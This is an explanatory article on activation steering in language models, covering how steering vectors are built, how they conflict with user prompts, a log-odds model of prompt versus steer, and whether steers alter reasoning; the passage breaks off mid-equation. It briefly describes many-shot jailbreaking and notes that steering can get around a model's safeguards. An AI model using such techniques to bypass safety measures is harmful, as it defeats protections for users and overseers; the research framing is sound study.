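# Conflicts between internal steering and the user's task in language models

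## What representation control is and how it can conflict with a task

Representation control changes a language model's behaviour by editing the intermediate results it computes as it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Researchers also call it activation steering, or just steering. They use it to make a model less prone to flattery or more willing to refuse harmful requests, and to test what a model's internal states represent.

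The term "representation control" comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). The paper divides its subject into "representation reading", which locates the internal state that goes with a concept such as honesty, and "representation control", which changes that state to change the output. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), keeps this division. Zou and colleagues warned that a method that reads a concept well may still fail to control it.

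Both the prompt and the steer influence a steered model's output. The prompt sets a task, which includes the correct answer and any format the user asked for. The steer pushes the output toward a target behaviour, which somebody chose separately and often before the prompt existed, so it may conflict with the task.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the word "cat" to show how a model processes a token. A tokenizer converts the word into an ID number, such as 1777. A lookup table converts the ID into a list of numbers, and the model adds information about the token's position in the text. The resulting list, called the token's activation, has 4,096 entries in a typical model with 7 billion parameters.

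The activation then passes through a stack of layers, about 32 in a model of that size. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads look back over the text so far and bring in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block then processes each token's activation by itself. Neither part replaces the activation. Each one computes a new list of the same length and adds it on, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. Leaving aside some rescaling between steps, the activation h after layer l is

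h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + feedforward_l

This running total is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a "shared communication channel", because later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

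Since every component contributes by addition, Ferrando and colleagues can write the final scores as a sum with one term per component. Steering adds a list of numbers halfway through the layers, which becomes one more term in the sum. It also has an indirect effect, because every later layer takes the altered stream as input and may compute something different.

### Building a steering vector

Steering works to the extent that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving activations along that direction increases the behaviour and moving them the opposite way reduces it. Braun reviews the evidence and concludes that this is roughly true for some concepts, including sentiment and refusal, but almost certainly not for all. Even when it is true, two directions can overlap, and steering along one then partly steers along the other.

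The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They started from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question for "corrigibility", meaning readiness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researchers ran the model on the question followed by A, ran it again on the same question followed by B, recorded the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, and subtracted. They did this for every pair in the dataset and averaged the results:

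v = average over all pairs of [ a(question + answer with the behaviour) − a(question + answer without it) ]

Here a(…) is the recorded activation. Whatever the two texts have in common cancels in the subtraction, and quirks of single questions tend to wash out over hundreds of pairs. The remainder is the difference-in-means vector. (The letters themselves differ too, and that difference cancels only if the behaviour sits under A about as often as under B.)

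Other methods use different examples but the same arithmetic. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), an automated pipeline takes the name and description of a character trait and writes prompts that draw out replies with and without it. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of replies. Some methods use statistics other than the mean. For example, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also tests the first principal component, the axis along which the differences between paired examples vary most.

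Applying the vector takes one line:

h' = h + m·v

Steering changes the activation h to h' = h + mv, where v is the steering vector and m is the steering strength. For example, if h = (1, 2), v = (0.5, −1) and m = 2, the steered activation is (2, 0). A negative m steers the model away from the behaviour. For a difference-in-means vector, m = 1 adds the difference between the average activations of the two sets of examples. A value of m means little outside its own experiment because vectors from different models and layers have different lengths.

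Researchers usually choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer with m at 1 and −1, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), some researchers pick the vector by hand, taking the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect, while others use a statistical measure. *Where Steering Signals Come From* reports the best accuracy across a grid of layers and strengths, which is a fair measure of a vector's potential but probably overstates how well an untuned vector would perform.

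The choice of token positions gets less attention but affects conflicts more directly. CAA adds the vector only at positions after the user's prompt, so the activations of the request stay intact and attention heads can still read from them. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) puts CAA and four other methods into a common framework. Those four edit every token, including those in the prompt, which changes the model's internal record of the user's request as well as its answer.

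Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering multipliers made open-ended text worse, as judged by human readers and GPT-4, so they kept the multiplier m within a moderate range.

The formula contains no term for the prompt, so a fixed vector pushes in the same direction whatever the input, which Zou and colleagues listed as a drawback. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) adds that CAA does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. A refusal vector pushes the model as hard when the user requests a cake recipe as when they request a bomb recipe, unless a gate (a rule that decides whether, where or how strongly to steer) limits it.

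### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Subtracting averages requires someone to name the behaviour in advance and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order. It is a small second network that learns a large catalogue of directions from a model's activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. Its first half converts an activation into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation from the few that are not:

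h ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ measures how active that direction is on the current token, and b is a constant. The entries in the long list are the autoencoder's latents, which many papers call features. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and latent activity, and the activity penalty keeps most latents at zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The latents may therefore fail to capture up to about a third of what the model computes at that layer.

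To steer, the researchers clamp a latent, holding it at a chosen value c. In the notation above, this adds dᵢ with strength m = c − fᵢ, so the push shrinks when the latent is already active, unlike CAA's. When c is several times the latent's highest natural value, subtracting fᵢ barely changes m. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in computer code. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum on a program without a bug, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced.

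### Why steer instead of prompting or fine-tuning

A developer who wants a cheerful model can write "be cheerful" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. This is often a better choice than steering. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, notes that steering methods still performed worse than prompting on AxBench, a benchmark with tasks such as mentioning a given concept in every answer. Wu also doubts the usual claim that steering takes little computation, or at least that this matters, because a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens.

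The better arguments for steering are that the multiplier lets users adjust its strength numerically, which wording does not, and that steering can add to the effect of a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat a system prompt in favour of corrigibility, and the model put an average probability of 0.79 on the corrigible answers. Adding the steering vector with a multiplier of 1 raised this to 0.93. Steering also raised the average for most of the seven behaviours they tested, though sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell slightly from 0.67 to 0.63.

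Fine-tuning (further training on examples) changes the model's weights, so its effects last until someone trains the model again or restores the old version, whereas steering stops when the developer switches it off. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) recommends steering when a change has to be targeted, temporary or interpretable. Steering is also quick to prepare. Panickssery and colleagues made a steering vector in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two.

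Steering requires access to a model's activations, so researchers outside the companies that own the strongest models work mostly with open-weight models of roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters. Results from those models may not carry over to the most capable systems of late 2026.

### Opposition, intrusion and side effects

Conflicts between a steer and a task come in three forms, and it helps to give them names, because different evidence bears on each.

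In *opposition*, the prompt asks for the reverse of the behaviour that steering targets. For example, a developer steers a coding model toward Python and the user asks for C++. One program can't be in both languages, so the model can't follow both. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) tested this case among others and found that steering often overrode the explicit request, at least in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

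In *intrusion*, the steer is unrelated to the task but appears in the answer anyway. The classic example is from May 2024, when Anthropic amplified the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked how to spend $10 would get a suggestion to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and a user who asked for a love story would get one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

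Intrusion can be harmless, as when the model still wrote a love story, but it can also make an answer wrong. In the same model, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to code that adds numbers. They clamped it to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This case is close to opposition, because the model can't treat the program as addition and still give the right output.

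A *side effect* is harder to notice, because the steering and the task have the same goal. The steering reduces a bad trait as intended but also changes something else. Anthropic fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that gave them traits such as malice and sycophancy, then subtracted the matching persona vectors while the models wrote. This weakened the traits but could also lower the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Side effects can also appear in other behaviours. Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering toward positive sentiment makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Unwanted changes in accuracy, text quality or other behaviours are called collateral damage.

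A conflict between steering and the prompt is not always a fault. Suppose a developer adds a safety vector for refusal and a user asks for help with making a weapon. The vector overrides the prompt, as the developer intended. Wu thinks the case for steering is strongest in this kind of work, because users can talk a model out of a system prompt that forbids something, whereas a trained steering method called Reference-free Preference Steering withstood such attempts in open Gemma models. The same resistance is a nuisance when the user is asking for C++. Steering can also weaken safety, since Templeton and colleagues were able to use latents to get around a model's safeguards. The arithmetic, h + m·v, is the same in all these cases, and whether an override counts as damage depends on whose wishes should prevail.

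## How the prompt and the steer add up in the model's choice

When a prompt and a steering vector favour different answers, the model's choice depends on the strength of each influence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for one version of this conflict, in which the prompt contains examples of a behaviour and the steering vector makes the same behaviour more or less likely. In this formula, the two influences add in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to that of its alternative. Log-odds of 0 correspond to an even chance, 2 to a probability of 0.88, and −2 to a probability of 0.12.

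### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

A model can pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt opens with several exchanges in which the user asks whether the assistant would say something, and the assistant always answers as a psychopath would. The more of these exchanges the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to answer the next question the same way.

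Bigelow and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference between two hypotheses, the persona c and its complement c′, which covers every other way of answering. After the model has read a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives the odds o of the persona:

o = p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible the persona was before any examples. The second ratio compares how well the two hypotheses explain the examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so examples and steering can each change one term without affecting the other.

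Take the examples first. Every answer in the prompt fits the persona, so every answer is evidence against the alternative. If all of them counted equally, N examples would supply evidence in proportion to N. Earlier work on long prompts found diminishing returns, however, and Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example contributes about A/n^α, for some constants A and α. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately

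γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α)

(The α is an exponent. It has nothing to do with steering strength, for which many papers use the same letter.)

For steering, the derivation assumes that the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the activation h, so that they equal w·h plus a constant for some fixed list of weights w. Steering replaces h with h + m·v, and

w·(h + m·v) = w·h + m·(w·v)

The product w·v is a single number, a, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Steering at strength m therefore adds a·m to the log-odds whatever the user has written. This is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as changing the model's prior and examples as supplying evidence.

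With b for the unsteered model's prior log-odds, the whole formula is

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of the persona's answer is p = σ(log o), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One intermediate formula in the paper has σ(−log o) instead. That contradicts the paper's own earlier definition and would make each added example lower the probability, so it looks like a slip.

The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when log o passes zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

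N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already above zero, the persona's answer leads without any examples.

### A worked example

Let a = 2, b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, illustrative values that keep the arithmetic easy. The formula becomes log o = 2m − 3 + √N, and the probability of the persona's answer is as follows.

| Steering strength | Examples needed for an even chance | Probability with 0 examples | With 9 | With 25 | With 49 |
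|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| m = 0 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| m = −1 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| m = −2 | 49 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Without steering, the prompt prevails after 9 examples. Steering against the persona raises the number to 25 at m = −1 and to 49 at m = −2. Each further unit of opposing strength raises it by more than the last, because each additional example has less effect. But √N grows without limit, so enough examples can overcome any fixed steering strength. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests. If the formula holds for very long prompts, a steering vector of fixed strength can increase the number of examples the attack needs but can't make it impossible.

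The formula also explains why behaviour can flip suddenly. Changing m from −0.5 to 0.5 adds 2 to the log-odds in every case. With no examples in the prompt, this raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, and most answers stay the same. With 9 examples, it raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, and the usual answer changes. With 49, the probability only rises from 0.95 to 0.99. A developer who tests a steer on short prompts could conclude that it does almost nothing, and then find that it changes the usual answer in a longer conversation.

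### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five persona datasets of yes-or-no questions, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 questions answered in character, followed by a new question, and they recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They steered with CAA vectors. For each model and dataset they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths.

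To test the predictions, they held out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities at the held-out strengths was 0.98, averaged over the five datasets. For the crossover points, it was 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

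These fits are very good for a formula with four constants. The predictions are mostly interpolation, though, since the fitting data usually included steering strengths on both sides of the held-out ones. Predictions were somewhat worse (0.87) for traits that the model already leaned toward, such as an interest in science. The results are also better evidence that the prompt and the steer add in log-odds than that the model updates beliefs in a Bayesian way. An ordinary logistic regression also adds its inputs in log-odds, and it isn't thought to have beliefs.

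The formula covers only a choice between two options and a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held for m between −3 and 3 on the first three personas but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilistic ones. Stronger steering made the model lose coherence, and the probability of each answer moved back toward 50%, even after many examples. In another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas in a non-linear way, or that their vectors failed to capture them.

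Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived a similar S-shaped curve from different assumptions. They analysed a much simplified language model in which a single matrix turns the activation into token scores. Each token z has a fixed margin M(z), its average log-probability in contexts that show the target concept minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering with strength m adds m·M(z) to the token's score, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change linearly with m, and the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve.

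For most single tokens, by contrast, probability rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. It rises while the token's margin is above the average margin under steering, then falls once tokens with larger margins have gained enough probability to raise the average above it. The peak comes at a different strength in each context, so no single strength suits every prompt, even in this simple model. The proofs unrealistically assume that each concept has its own separate set of words, but the predicted patterns also appeared in eleven actual language models.

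The evidence from free text is looser. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a few examples in the prompt often gave most of the available gain for broadly defined targets, which fits diminishing returns. Raising the steering strength in Qwen-2.5-7B made the target concept more prominent, but past a moderate range the model followed instructions noticeably less well.

### Steering against an explicit request

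Users usually give instructions, which have no N to put into the formula. An instruction could be treated as a single strong piece of evidence, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test that. Rahman and colleagues come closer with their code-steering experiment, in which the prompt asked for one programming language or library and the steering vector favoured another.

The researchers used five pairs of programming languages or libraries: Python and C++; PyTorch and TensorFlow (machine learning); STL and Boost (C++ libraries); Matplotlib and Seaborn (plotting); and NumPy and CuPy (numerical arrays). The Python and C++ prompts came from MultiPL-E, a set of 162 programming problems. For each of the other four pairs, ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts asking for each option and 100 neutral prompts. The researchers used half of the prompts to pick the best layer for a difference-in-means vector and the other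 half for testing. They added the vector at every token and had another model, Qwen3-32B, judge which language or library each program used.

With neutral prompts, the three models nearly always chose common options such as Python and NumPy, and rarely chose C++, Boost or CuPy. These default preferences seemed to affect how well steering worked when the prompt asked for the opposite. Steering overrode the request most effectively when it favoured PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL or NumPy, and was weaker and less consistent when it favoured Boost, Seaborn or CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed the strongest overrides and the largest gap between common and rare targets. Llama3.1-8B showed the same pattern more mildly.

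This is roughly what the log-odds formula predicts. A rarely used library starts with a low b, so the same push leaves it short of the crossover. But the experiment can't rule out another explanation: the model may have been trained on little CuPy code, which would yield a poor CuPy vector and therefore a small a. The vector also changed the tokens of the request, so it may have weakened the instruction as well as opposed it.

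The experiment did not measure whether the steered programs were correct. The judge labelled only the language or library, so a broken Python program counted the same as a working one. The results show which language or library the model used, but not what else the user lost through steering.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested one steering vector under six persona prompts. The vector tracks which tasks a model prefers in its normal assistant role. The model was offered two tasks, with the vector added at the tokens describing one and subtracted at the tokens describing the other. The average probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95 as the steer moved from one extreme to the other. The swing for individual personas ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, so the effect was similar whatever persona the prompt set.

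On open-ended prompts, however, the same vector could strengthen whichever persona was active, apparently making an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A sum of separate terms can't describe this, because the prompt determined the vector's effect. The addition formula is best supported where the model picks between two fixed answers.

### Differences between individual prompts

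Even with two fixed answers, the formula describes averages. Each of Bigelow and colleagues' data points is a mean over 100 randomly drawn prompts, and the constant a is the typical effect of the vector across them. The effect varies widely between individual prompts and can have the wrong sign.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) first reported this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measured how fast the log-odds of the target answer over the other answer rose with *m*. These log-odds equal the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other. The slope, which they call steerability, corresponds to *a* in the formula. They computed it for each input in 40 datasets, using chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). Every behaviour included some inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost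 half the inputs were "anti-steerable" in this sense.

Part of the reason was a trivial bias toward certain answer labels. On some datasets the vector worked much better when the target answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or B rather than A. This bias appeared even though the researchers had balanced the answer labels when they built the vectors.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a more general cause. They built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using seven kinds of training prompt. All seven kinds moved the answers in the intended direction on average, but for about a third of the test inputs the answers moved the other way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 3 for two thirds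 of inputs and lowers them by 1 for the rest. The average shift is 1.67, even though a third of the inputs moved in the wrong direction.

Braun's longer thesis on the same experiments breaks the results down by type of training prompt. Between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type, so better prompts didn't solve the problem. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average shift in log-odds was between 2.12 and 3.15, but 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half did.

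Braun's explanation starts with how CAA computes the steering vector, which is by averaging the differences between paired activations. When these differences point in different directions, they partly cancel. Dividing their average length by the length of the resulting vector therefore measures how much their directions disagree, with a ratio of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences all have similar lengths, a ratio of 4 means that a typical one is about 75 degrees away from the steering vector. Adding such a vector moves the activation in a direction that has little to do with the behaviour in most of the examples used to compute it.

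A related measure works on newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of examples:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In artificial data, where the researchers knew the true direction of the behaviour, the ratio was high when the steering vector pointed along that direction. A developer can compute the ratio before steering, so it is useful for rejecting a bad vector. But it can't predict which inputs will go wrong, because it has only one value per dataset and layer.

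Predicting the outcome for a single input is harder. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed steering strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Before the model finishes its answer, the paper's method uses the model's internal states to try to predict whether that steering attempt will succeed.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors built under other prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the vectors generally worked less well than before. The loss tended to be larger where the change of prompt had altered the unsteered model's behaviour more, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). This means that a in the formula depends somewhat on the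 prompt. A constant a may still be an adequate approximation for averages, but a vector is likely to do a little worse than its test results suggest when it conflicts with the prompt.

### Steering between conflicting instructions

Sometimes the developer's system prompt asks for one thing and the user asks for the opposite. A steer can then support either side. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose, and tested eight open-weight models on them. The models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B followed it least often, and the researchers chose that model for their steering experiments because any improvement would have to overcome a strong tendency not to follow the system prompt.

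Before the model began to answer, a linear classifier reading the activation at the last token of the prompt could predict which side would prevail with 97% accuracy (averaged over the two outcomes). Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions were 80% accurate, so the activation held considerable information beyond those two factors.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four conflicts, with each instruction taking a turn in the system prompt. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of usable answers. Steering along the direction that best separates the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Training a separate classifier for each conflict and steering along the average of the four directions worked much better, raising compliance to 53.0% at m = 7. At m = 5, the average direction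 reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached between 11% and 26%.

A likely reason is how the best-separating direction is computed. The computation starts from the difference in means and then gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little within each group. Small differences along these directions are very useful to a classifier, but the model's later layers may hardly use them. Averaging over several conflicts, by contrast, tends to cancel what is specific to JSON or verb tenses and keep what the conflicts share.

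Steering with the average direction still did not reliably make the model obey the system prompt. When the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, steering raised compliance with the system prompt to 85%. When the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain English, compliance stayed near zero. A pure signal for "follow the system prompt" should have helped in both cases, so the vector probably also favours particular formats. Some of the successes were also dubious. In one test at m = 5, the system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked for tips on saving money in the past tense. The model replied in the future tense that the user would find no way to save, and the automatic check counted this as compliant because it contained no past-tense verbs.

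This evidence comes from one model and four conflicts over format and style. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers 24 families of binary concepts, also found that some concepts could be read from the activations at a layer where adding their vectors had no effect, because the directions didn't line up with the model's output. Steering worked only at later layers, where the directions did line up. A score for this alignment correlated with the size of the steering effect at between 0.72 and 0.87.

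## Whether a steer changes the reasoning or only pushes the answer

The log-odds formula predicts how often a steered model gives each answer, but not how the model reaches that answer. A steer might change something the model reasons from, so that it correctly solves a slightly different problem. Or it might make one answer more likely regardless of what the reasoning implies. Both raise the log-odds of the target answer, so we can't distinguish them from the answers alone.

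*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives an example in which a fruit stand sells papayas, mangoes and limes. Limes are the cheapest, and papayas cost more than limes. The model must choose whether it is plausible or implausible that limes are the cheapest. A steered 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote that limes are the cheapest and papayas more expensive, then chose "No, the statement is implausible". If the steer had changed the model's internal record of the prices, the model might have reasoned that papayas are cheapest before answering no, which would have been wrong but coherent.

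As a made-up example, suppose correct reasoning gives "yes" log-odds of 3 over "no", a probability of 0.95. A steer that adds 5 toward "no" without changing the reasoning brings the log-odds to −2 and the probability of "yes" down to 0.12. Checking the reasoning for mistakes wouldn't help, because it contains none. A developer who wanted the steer to improve the model's reasoning would only have made the model favor one label, which fails when the other label is correct.

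### Editing a value that the model computes from

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task in which changing the state and pushing the answer have different consequences. The model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. The states are the eight elements of a group (a set with a multiplication rule), and each move multiplies the current state by one of them. One of the two groups they used is the quaternion group, made up of 1, i, j, k and their negatives. In this group, i times j is k, but j times i is −k. The letter depends only on which moves occurred, while the sign also depends on their order, so the model has to track the sign step by step. The other group, the symmetries of a square, has a different rule for the order-dependent part.

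The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these running states. They then gave it a correct record up to some point and edited the layer-12 activation at the token for the current sign. The edit added the difference between the average activations for the two signs, restricted to 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions. The text still showed the original sign.

Suppose the text shows k, the edit changes the internal value to −k, and the next move is i. Since i times k is −j and i times −k is j, a model that computes from the edited value should write a plus sign next. The model's next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the other group. With control edits in other directions, also limited to 16 dimensions, it matched in about 2% of cases.

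To test whether the edit simply favoured a plus sign, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the move. In the example, j times −k is −i, so the next sign should be a minus. The model's answers changed with the move. The sign that fitted the actual move beat the sign that fitted the alternative by 57 percentage points in one group and 68 in the other. In a second control, the researchers copied in an activation from another text, where the counterfactual state had actually occurred but the next move led to a different sign. The model applied the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, and otherwise gave the sign from the other text.

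The result held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%. When Qwen wrote the earlier states itself, agreement was 90% for the square but 66% for the quaternions, below the 70% threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The result also depended on training, since neither the original model nor a version trained to give only the final state used the edited value. So a model can compute from an edited activation, but these models had learned to write down the value that the researchers edited, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary steering.

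### Steering with function vectors

Shih and colleagues then tested a common kind of steer called a function vector, which is an average of a model's activations on a task. Adding it makes the model perform that task. They wrote English-to-Spanish translation prompts with ten English words and their translations, followed by a new word. They also made shuffled versions, in which the same English words had the wrong translations. They copied the outputs of attention heads from correct prompts into shuffled ones and chose the heads that most improved the answers. Then they averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts and added the resulting vector at the last token of a shuffled prompt.

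If the vector recreates the state that a correct prompt produces, then copying that state directly should also work, and so should a vector about as large as the natural difference between the two prompts. The researchers tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model, using present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 7, m = 15) and translation in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 8, m = 10). They chose these settings because steering worked well there.

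They measured how much each change raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. This produced the correct answer on all 64 prompts and raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the other effects as fractions of those gains.

| Change at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
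|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, same full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and vectors of natural size had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the intended one.

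The ratio of 77 may be less damning than it sounds. The attention heads behind the Qwen vector appear to lie in layers 16 to 18, but the researchers added the vector at layer 7, where even a correct prompt may not yet have changed the last token's activation much. Copying one activation also leaves the shuffled examples in place, so they can still affect later layers. The test therefore rules out a task state held in one token at that layer, but not one spread over several tokens or built in later layers.

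The researchers also tested whether a steer makes a lasting change. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving whatever the layers in between had computed from it. All fourteen vectors they tested lost their task-specific effect unless they were subtracted late, at around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Before those layers, what the model had computed from the vector was not enough to sustain the effect without it.

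The last test separated the meaning of an answer from its label by having the prompt assign the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapping the assignment. A steer toward the correct answer should favour whichever label stands for it. Based on the averages the paper reports, steering Qwen lowered the log-odds of the first label by about 1.4 under one assignment and 0.8 under the other, so it pushed toward the second label both times. In Llama, the effect was close to zero under one assignment and about 0.5 toward the first label under the other. The part of the effect that varied with the assignment pushed slightly toward the wrong label in both models. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama only 70%, but the steering result was no better on questions that the models had answered correctly under both assignments.

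A fixed push toward certain words can't explain the translation result, even though the result looks like an output push. The correct and wrong answers came from the same set of Spanish words, so favouring Spanish in general would not separate them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports similar evidence across 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering reached 82% to 98% accuracy on past tenses and 85% to 100% on plurals, even though each input needs a different word. The prompts also named the task, which accounts for some of that accuracy. When Nadaf converted the vectors into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens formed no coherent list, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. That conversion is unreliable in early layers, where the vectors worked best, so the variety of correct answers is stronger evidence. Later layers evidently do something with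 a function vector, but neither paper establishes what.

### When a steer amounts to a bias on the labels

For a steer at the last layer, simple algebra shows when it is only an output push. Leaving aside a final rescaling step and a constant, the model scores each token by multiplying the activation h by that token's output weights w. With two labels, C for "contradiction" and E for "entailment", the log-odds are

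log-odds of C over E = h·w_C − h·w_E = h·(w_C − w_E)

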